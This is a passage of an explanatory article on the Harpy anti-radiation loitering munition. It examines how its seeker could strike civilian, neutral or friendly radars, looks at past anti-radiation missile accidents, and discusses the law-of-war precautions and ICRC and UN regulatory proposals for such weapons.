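All six airport radars fit inside the military ranges on every measurement except power, and power is of little use to a seeker that has no measure of its distance from the radar. A 1,400 kW radar 100 km away produces as strong a signal as a 140 kW radar with the same antenna at 32 km.

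This doesn't show that Harpy would confuse them. The military column covers a whole class of radars in all their modes, and a library entry for one model in one mode would be much narrower. An entry could also specify how the radar changes frequency. According to the ITU, airport radars commonly use two frequencies and occasionally four, while some air-defence radars can change frequency freely across their band but can also run on just two frequencies. An entry that required constant frequency changes would miss these air-defence radars in their two-frequency mode, but if it accepted two fixed frequencies, it would lose its best means of excluding airport radars.

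### Radars with several owners

Civilian and military radars sometimes emit the same signal. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of Defense both operate long-range air traffic radars between 1,300 and 1,350 MHz. NTIA counts 364 frequency assignments in this band, including 193 for the FAA and 165 for the armed services. One assignment may cover many radars, so these figures are not radar counts, but they show how extensively civilian and military users share the band. Both also run airport surveillance radars. If an air base and a civilian airport use the same model, a library entry for the air base's radar will also match the airport's.

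The armed services also have tactical radars in the 1,300–1,350 MHz band. NTIA notes that these are easier to retune than air traffic radars, partly so that crews can change frequency to reduce their exposure to hostile forces. A radar that keeps changing frequency is therefore more likely to be military, but this does not prove who owns it, and a tactical radar may also stay on one frequency.

Opposing armies can also own the same type of radar. Russia and Ukraine both entered their war with Soviet-designed air-defence radars. A munition that recognises only the radar type could not tell a Russian set from a Ukrainian one, so a planner who listed that type as a target could rely only on location to protect friendly crews.

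At sea, the map is less reliable because the radars move. In the invented plan, three hours pass between launch and the end of the patrol, and a ship at 20 knots covers 111 km in that time. A neutral frigate that was far outside the patrol area when the crew loaded the program could be inside it by then. Even if the frigate stayed outside, it could still be within the seeker's line of sight.

Merchant ships are particularly at risk when the target is a warship. Navies often fit commercial navigation radars to their ships, and a warship that wants to hide may switch off everything else. An attacker might therefore want to add the navigation radar to Harpy's library, but then every tanker and ferry carrying the same model would also match.

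### Decoys and a misplaced patrol area

A decoy is a transmitter that imitates a radar so that the enemy wastes weapons on it. It can work whatever direction Harpy comes from, as long as the defender keeps it transmitting. Defense Update claims that conventional countermeasures are "not useful" against Harpy because its deployment is less predictable than that of a missile like HARM. That reasoning makes sense for defences that depend on the direction of an attack, but is less convincing for decoys.

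An attacker fooled by a decoy usually loses only a munition, but a decoy placed near people endangers them. A defender can put a small transmitter in many more places than a real radar with its trucks and generators. Careful signal matching offers limited protection, since a perfect imitation would pass any signal test that the real radar passes. Air forces can create a similar hazard by accident when they train their pilots with transmitters that imitate enemy radars. If one were left on where Harpy could detect it, it would look exactly like a target.

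A navigation error can put the wrong people at risk even when the library is correct. In the earlier example, an uncorrected crosswind put Harpy 18 km off course after an hour. If all of that error were to the north, Harpy would search only 10% of the hypothetical patrol area, which is 20 km from south to north. A radar of a listed type just north of the intended area, perhaps in a neighbouring country that uses the same radars, would then be directly below the patrol.

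A programmed boundary on attacks might not help either, because an 18 km error in Harpy's estimate of its own position would shift the boundary by the same distance. Harpy could then attack a radar outside the permitted area because its computer had wrongly calculated that the radar was inside.

### When Harpy hits the right radar

An attack on a radar can harm civilians even when the radar is a listed military type, in the right place and with the right owner. The seeker would receive much the same signal from a battery in a hospital car park as from one in an empty field.

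The warhead's fragments also endanger anyone near the antenna. If a warhead scattered 2,000 fragments (an invented number) evenly in all directions, about one would pass through every six square metres at a distance of 30 m. A standing person presents roughly half a square metre, so someone in the open there would have about an 8% chance of being hit. This rough estimate ignores the blast and the fragments' uneven spread, and a wall would stop many of the fragments.

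Losing the radar may also endanger people far from it. The ITU describes airport surveillance as a critical safety service that helps aircraft avoid collisions as they approach and land. Controllers have other ways to keep aircraft apart, but they may have to change procedures with little warning. Airliners could also lose radar coverage without any error by Harpy. If an en-route radar also supplied data to an air-defence network, a commander might consider it a military target and deliberately add it to Harpy's library.

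### How small error rates add up

When many radars are on the air, each needs only a small chance of a false match to make a wrong attack fairly likely. In an invented area with 20 radars, 2 are listed hostile radars and 18 belong to other people. Each of the 18 has a 2% chance of causing a false match at some point in the mission, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is

$$1-0.98^{18}\approx 0.30$$

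or about 30%.

What Harpy attacks also depends on whether the two hostile radars transmit. If both transmit and match, and the matching signals reach the seeker in random order, the first match is false in about 11% of missions. If both are off, every match is false, and the chance that Harpy finds a wrong radar to attack is the full 30%. In this example, then, turning off the hostile radars nearly triples the risk to everyone else. Palladyne AI says Harpy is good at waiting out radars that stay silent.

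The same effect appears over many missions. If each hostile radar transmits and matches in half of them, about 26% of all matches are false. If each does so in only one mission in ten, the share rises to 64%, with no change to the seeker or its library.

The real rates are secret, and 2% is not an estimate of them. The next table shows how much the result depends on the rate and on the number of other radars. Sixty other radars might be realistic for a coast with a busy shipping lane, since a Harpy at 3,000 m has a line of sight far beyond its patrol area.

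| Chance of a false match per radar | At least one among 18 radars | At least one among 60 radars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 26% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 60% | 95% |

Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting on weapons with growing range and endurance makes it harder to predict where, when and against whom they use force. One reason, shown in the table, is that a planner who has checked the seeker against 18 known radars has learned little about an area where 42 more may appear during the patrol.

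The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each radar matches independently of the others. If all 18 radars were the same model with the same settings, they would probably all match or all fail to match. At 2%, a false match would then occur in only one mission in fifty, but all 18 radars would match in that mission. A single Harpy could still destroy only one of them. A large salvo with the same library could destroy many, so errors that occur together are less frequent but potentially much worse.

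### Three cases of stray missiles

In three cases, older anti-radiation weapons hit friendly forces or a neutral country. The commonly repeated accounts of these cases agree in outline, but not always on dates and other details.

In April 1972, American aircraft off North Vietnam mistakenly hit an American warship, USS *Worden*, with two Shrike anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals. The missiles burst above the ship, killing one sailor and wounding others. Ground crews chose a Shrike's seeker for a particular frequency band before take-off, and the missile had no library of radar types like Harpy's. Harpy could in principle ignore a ship whose radar was in the right band but had the wrong pulse pattern. However, it would not ignore a ship carrying a listed type of radar, and it may encounter many more ships during hours of patrol than a missile does in a short flight.

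On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM hit a house on the edge of Sofia, Bulgaria, about 50 km from the border. Nobody was hurt. NATO said that one of its aircraft had fired at a Yugoslav radar. The missile probably lost the radar's signal and flew on, though this is an inference. If so, it hit the house because it had no target and no way of returning, rather than because it had homed in on the wrong radar. Harpy can probably break off its attack and resume its patrol if the signal stops early enough, and it has a set place to destroy itself. But it can fly several times as far as a HARM, so a Harpy with a serious navigation fault could come down much farther from the battlefield.

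In March 2003, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq after its radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody. Another Patriot battery had recently shot down a British Tornado, so the pilot had good reason to take the lock seriously. The pilot mistook a friendly radar for a threat before launch, and the HARM then hit the radar it was fired at. Harpy has no pilot on board who could make this mistake under pressure, or who could recognise a friendly battery from a briefing or a radio call. If the Patriot's signal matched one in Harpy's library, Harpy could attack the radar even if it had never threatened Harpy.

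In all three cases the missiles had short flights, and a pilot chose when to fire. Their record should not be used to estimate Harpy's, which could be better or worse. Harpy has a library check that Shrike lacked, but it searches for much longer, and its crew may not know which radar it will find.

### What is known about Harpy's own record?

The main published accounts of Harpy contain no documented strike on an unintended radar, but none was written to catalogue accidents. A thorough search of military records and the press in the countries that own Harpy could still find such a strike.

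Even Harpy's successful attacks are poorly documented. IAI claims success in combat but gives no cases or numbers. Singsit (2026) reports in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* that armed forces have used Harpy and Harop against radar sites, but names no incident. Indian media reported in May 2025 that India had used Harpys against Pakistani air-defence radars, while Pakistan's army said the drones it had shot down were Harops. Wreckage might not quickly show which drone was used, because the Harpy NG uses the Harop's airframe.

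It isn't even certain which countries could have such a record. Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users, and Defense Update adds Chile. Azerbaijan's use of loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh attracted much attention, but Defense Update lists the country only as a Harop customer, so that war provides little evidence about a seeker that chooses radars by their signals.

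The lack of a known accident proves little, because Harpy has no long, public record of launches over areas full of civilian radars. Nobody has published the number of combat launches. If an army had launched 10 Harpys without a wrong attack, the true rate of wrong attacks could still be as high as 26% per launch, at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit would fall to about 6% after 50 launches without a wrong attack, and to 1% after roughly 300.

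Some mistakes might also never become public. An army that destroyed a civilian radar could blame another weapon or say the radar had a military purpose, and the owner might not know which munition hit it. If Harpy hit a decoy or an abandoned radar, people outside the two armies might never hear of it.

IAI must have tested the weapon, since it fitted landing gear to prototypes to recover them, but successful test flights would not necessarily reveal this problem. On a remote range with one target radar and few other radar signals, Harpy could hit the target every time even with a poorly written library. A more informative test would play recordings of airport, weather and ship radars into the seeker and count the matches. Engineers could do this in a laboratory, but no results of such a test are public.

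## What precautions can the people who launch Harpy take?

The law of war has no special rules for loitering munitions, so the people who launch Harpy have to apply its general rules on attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules in the most detail, but it binds only the states that have joined it. Of the countries that reportedly own Harpy, China, South Korea and Chile have joined, but Israel, India and Turkey have not. The United States, where Palladyne AI is licensed to build the weapon, has not joined either.

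Most of the duties still bind these countries because they are also customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. The table follows the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that cites both the treaty and the ICRC's study of customary law. The rule numbers refer to what the ICRC considers customary law, and the United States has criticised the study's methods.

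| Duty | Article of Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | 48, 52(2) | 7, 8 |
| Make no indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | 11–13 |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 |
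| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Among targets of similar value, choose the least dangerous to civilians | 57(3) | 21 |
| Review new weapons before adopting them | 36 | none cited |

### Which radars are lawful targets?

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC counts military radars as military objectives by nature, so an air-defence radar will normally be a lawful target wherever it stands. An airport radar becomes a lawful target only through its use, for example if it passes aircraft positions to a missile battery, and only for as long as it does so.

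Harpy can't detect when an airport radar stops supplying data to a missile battery, because the radar sends the same pulses whether its data go to a control tower, a battery or both. If the airport stops supplying the battery at 03:00, a Harpy that took off at 02:15 with this radar in its library can still attack the radar at 04:00. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who doubt whether a normally civilian object is being used for military purposes must presume that it isn't. A planner who wants to add an airport radar to the library therefore needs outside evidence of its military use and a good reason to expect that use to last for the whole patrol.

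The ICRC argues that objects that are military objectives by nature are usually much easier to tell apart from civilian objects. It gives the example of a military submarine, whose signature a merchant ship is unlikely to match. The argument applies well to a missile-guidance radar, which has few civilian counterparts, but less well to a search radar, since an air base and a civilian airport may use the same model.

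In the ICRC's view, someone who activates an autonomous weapon against military vehicles without knowing what other objects could trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful. Users must also understand the sensor and the target profile. A Harpy crew should therefore know which other radars in the area match the library, which depends on its tolerances. If a distant programming centre wrote the library, the crew would at least need a list of the radars that match it.

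States that have joined the treaty must also review a new weapon before they adopt it, and again after any change to how it works or what effects it has. A new library entry changes what Harpy attacks, so states have good reason to repeat the legal review whenever an entry adds a type of radar that civilians also use.

### How can planners judge an attack hours in advance?

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a further decision after that. By then, the user must have judged every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any time during the operation, and allowed for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the invented plan for one patrol area, the user must therefore finish these judgments by 02:15 at the latest, although a strike may happen nearly three hours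 later.

Planners must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The ICRC discusses a case similar to Harpy's, in which a force launches loitering weapons at enemy radars as part of a larger air attack. The planner may then count how destroying each radar contributes to the whole operation, but the operation must have definite limits. In the invented plan, friendly aircraft cross the coast until 05:00 and Harpy patrols until 05:15. An attack at 05:10 could harm as many civilians as one at 04:00, but it would come too late to protect those aircraft. A careful planner would end the patrol at 05:00 or have another reason to continue for the last 15 minutes.

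The harm also depends on where the radar stands, which the planner may not know. If every possible strike has to be lawful, the planner must consider the worst place in the rectangle where a battery could plausibly park. Someone who reads the rule less strictly could argue that it covers harm an attacker "may expect", and that a battery probably won't park beside the only hospital. That argument is easier to defend for a remote valley than for a town, where almost any parking place is near a home.

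Harpy also can't choose the safer of two similar targets, because it attacks whichever radar comes on first. The planner can follow the rule only indirectly, by keeping homes outside the area where Harpy may attack.

An armed force could warn civilians in general terms to stay away from air-defence sites, without naming the time and place, which would reveal the attack. A general warning would do little to help the enemy, because radar crews already assume that they are targets.

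### Can anyone cancel the attack?

The duty to cancel is the hardest to meet. Suppose a camera drone shows at 03:40 that the Type A battery has parked beside a block of flats. The crew has good reason to stop the attack, but without a data link it can't call Harpy back. If nobody is watching the area, the crew won't learn of the danger. Harpy can probably break off an attack when a radar goes silent, but that ability doesn't help here because it depends only on the radar's signal, whether or not civilians are nearby.

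The law requires only feasible precautions, but the ICRC does not accept the lack of a link as a general excuse for being unable to cancel an attack. It says that instructions given before an attack are not enough on their own, and that planners must also consider precautions that a different weapon would have made possible. If a Harop could destroy the same radar and let an operator call off the attack, the rules may require the crew to use the Harop. A commander could still reasonably justify using the Harpy in some cases, since feasibility includes military considerations. If the enemy jams radio links, the Harop's operator might lose control of it, and sending a crewed aircraft would put a pilot at risk.

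According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The basic Harpy appears to be an exception. When operators can't do this, the ICRC wants the weapon to have an effective way to destroy or disable itself, plus a backup that deactivates it. Harpy destroys itself if it finds no radar, but nobody has published whether it has a backup.

### What do smaller areas and shorter patrols cost?

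Planners can reduce the number of radars that Harpy might attack by mistake, but most ways of doing this also make Harpy less likely to find the enemy's radar. Armies that own Harpy have not published how much such limits reduce its effectiveness, so the effects described here are inferences.

A simple way to compare two plans is to multiply the area by the length of the patrol:

$$900\ \text{km}^2\times 9\ \text{h}=8{,}100\ \text{km}^2\text{-hours}$$

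$$100\ \text{km}^2\times 2\ \text{h}=200\ \text{km}^2\text{-hours}$$

The smaller plan has about one-fortieth of the larger plan's exposure. Suppose an unexpected radar that matches Harpy's library turns up once in every 4,000 km²-hours on average (an invented rate). Harpy then has an 87% chance of meeting at least one under the larger plan and a 5% chance under the smaller one.

If the planners have no idea where the enemy battery is, however, the smaller plan reduces their chance of covering it in proportion to the cut in area and time. If the battery could be anywhere in the 900 km² and could transmit briefly at any time in the nine hours, the smaller plan would cover it in only 2.5% of cases. But if reconnaissance puts the battery in a particular 100 km² with 80% confidence, and a planned air raid has a 90% chance of making it transmit within a particular two hours, the smaller plan covers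 it in 72% of cases. Tight limits therefore reduce the chance of success much less for an attacker who knows roughly where and when to look than for one who bought Harpy because it can search for targets whose location is unknown.

The calculation assumes that Harpy attacks only inside its patrol area, which is uncertain. If Harpy can also attack outside it, shrinking the area does little, because Harpy's line of sight from 3,000 m is about 225 km whether the area is 10 or 30 km wide. A shorter patrol would still help, and so would flying lower. At 300 m, the line of sight is about 71 km and the area in view is a tenth as large. But hills would then hide more enemy radars, and anti-aircraft guns could reach Harpy more easily.

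### No-attack zones and the AARGM

Planners can also mark places that a weapon must not strike. The American AARGM (Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile), an improved HARM, has such a feature, called "geographic specificity". Larratt (2009), in *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM)*, lists the settings that planners make before flight, including a file describing the target, geographic limits that follow the rules of engagement, and "impact avoidance zones". The missile finds its position with satellite and inertial navigation, and uses a receiver to find the direction of the enemy radar. At the end of its flight, it searches for the target with its own small radar, even if the enemy has stopped transmitting.

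In a test in August 2008, the missile had to attack an air-defence unit that switched off its radar near civilian structures and vehicles. Larratt reports that the missile hit the unit directly and did not engage the civilian structures. This is encouraging, but it is a single test, and Larratt directed the programme at the manufacturer. The test also shows little about whether the missile would spare a civilian radar with a signal similar to the target's, because the civilian objects he lists are buildings and vehicles.

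No public description of Harpy mentions no-attack zones. To avoid attacking radars inside one, Harpy would have to estimate where each radar is, and its estimate may be poor from far away. In the earlier example, a one-degree error in the angle could make the estimated position of a radar 34 km away wrong by as much as 9 km. To protect everything within 3 km of a hospital, planners would therefore have to draw a no-attack circle around it with a radius of 12 km. If the hospital were in the middle of the 30 km by 20 km patrol area in the invented plan, about 416 of the area's 600 km² would be off limits.

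Harpy could tell much more accurately whether a radar is inside a zone by checking again just before it dives. From 3,000 m directly overhead, an error of one degree amounts to only about 50 m on the ground, so the zone would need hardly any margin as long as Harpy knew its own position. But Harpy might spend ten minutes flying to a radar that it then has to leave alone. An enemy who learned where the zones were could also put its radars inside them. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but an enemy who did so anyway could still track pilots with those radars.

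### Four other precautions

| Precaution | How it reduces the risk | Likely military cost |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower library | Fewer radars can trigger a dive | Harpy misses radars that vary their signals or use wartime modes |
| A survey of civilian emitters | Planners can compare known signals with the library before launch | It takes time and aircraft, and the flights may alert the enemy |
| A warning to one's own forces | Friendly crews can switch off listed radars or move away | It leaves a gap in their own air defence, and more people know the plan |
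| A data link | A person can cancel the attack | The enemy may jam it or detect Harpy's transmissions, and a distant patrol needs a relay |

These precautions work better when the patrol is short. A friendly battery can keep its radar off for two hours more easily than for nine, and a survey from the previous evening is more likely to be accurate at 03:00 than at noon. Neutral ships are harder to protect, because a warning broadcast to them would also reach the enemy.

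A survey can't find a radar that was switched off at the time, but planners can learn about many civilian radars without flying, from published frequency bands and sometimes published positions. Engineers could also test the seeker in a laboratory with recordings of civilian radars, then remove or narrow any library entry that matched them. This is probably the cheapest measure in the table, because it needs no change to the munition.

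A data link on Harpy could just receive a coded order to break off, so the enemy would have no transmission from the aircraft to detect. Because Harpy would send no reports, the crew would have to learn about the danger from another source, such as the drone that saw the flats. Jamming could still block the order, but Harpy would then be no harder to stop than it is without a link.

### Is careful planning enough?

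Some governments hold that existing law is sufficient. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that the law of war fully applies to these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how people control them.

For Harpy, the best argument on this side is that few objects resemble a missile-guidance radar, so a commander who knows the area, has checked the other emitters and keeps the patrol short has already made the judgement the law requires. Artillery shells can't be recalled either, and armies fire them at places they can't see. But a shell lands within a minute or two, so the gunners' information has little time to go out of date. Harpy may attack hours after launch, and its crew doesn't know where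 it will strike.

Bode and Watts want states to preserve "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions. They also call for limits on how long and over how large an area loitering munitions may operate, and for a ban on using them autonomously in populated areas. The basic Harpy would fail the first requirement even over an empty desert, because nobody assesses the particular radar before the dive. Meeting it would in effect require a data link and an operator with enough information to judge the target. Harpy would then lose its main advantage against an enemy who can jam communications, which is that it works without a link.

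Both sides accept that a person must make the legal judgement, but they disagree about whether that person may judge a type of object in a given place and period or must judge each object separately. The case for relying on planning is fairly strong for a guidance radar in a small area that someone surveyed the same day, but much weaker for a nine-hour search for common search radars along a busy coast. Outsiders also can't check how carefully armies plan, so Bode and Watts ask states to publish more about the control operators have and the training they receive.

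### What would the Red Cross rules permit?

The ICRC's proposals fall between these positions. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricting the rest. The effects on Harpy in the next table are inferences from these proposals.

| ICRC proposal | Likely effect on Harpy |
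|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Harpy could pass if it uses fixed rules and its users know what the library accepts |
| Ban weapons that target people | Harpy would pass, because it targets radars, although an attack may kill the crew |
| Attack only military objectives by nature | Users could list air-defence radars but not airport radars, even ones with a military use |
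| Limit the area, duration and scale of use | Long searches of large areas would be hard to justify |
| Use them only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Users would have to avoid towns, ports and busy shipping lanes |
| Require supervision and the means to deactivate the weapon, or self-destruction where necessary | A Harpy with a suitable link could pass; without one, it would depend on how states applied the exception |

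Under these rules, an army could probably still send Harpy for an hour or two against a battery in an uninhabited area, but it could not send one to search a populated coast for any listed radar that came on.

In August, the ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the UN experts' draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC wanted it restored because an object that is military only through its use may have become civilian again by the time of the strike. Without the restriction, a commander could more easily justify adding an airport radar to Harpy's library.

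The experts agreed on a non-binding text in early September, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported. In November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty behind the talks, gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding agreement.
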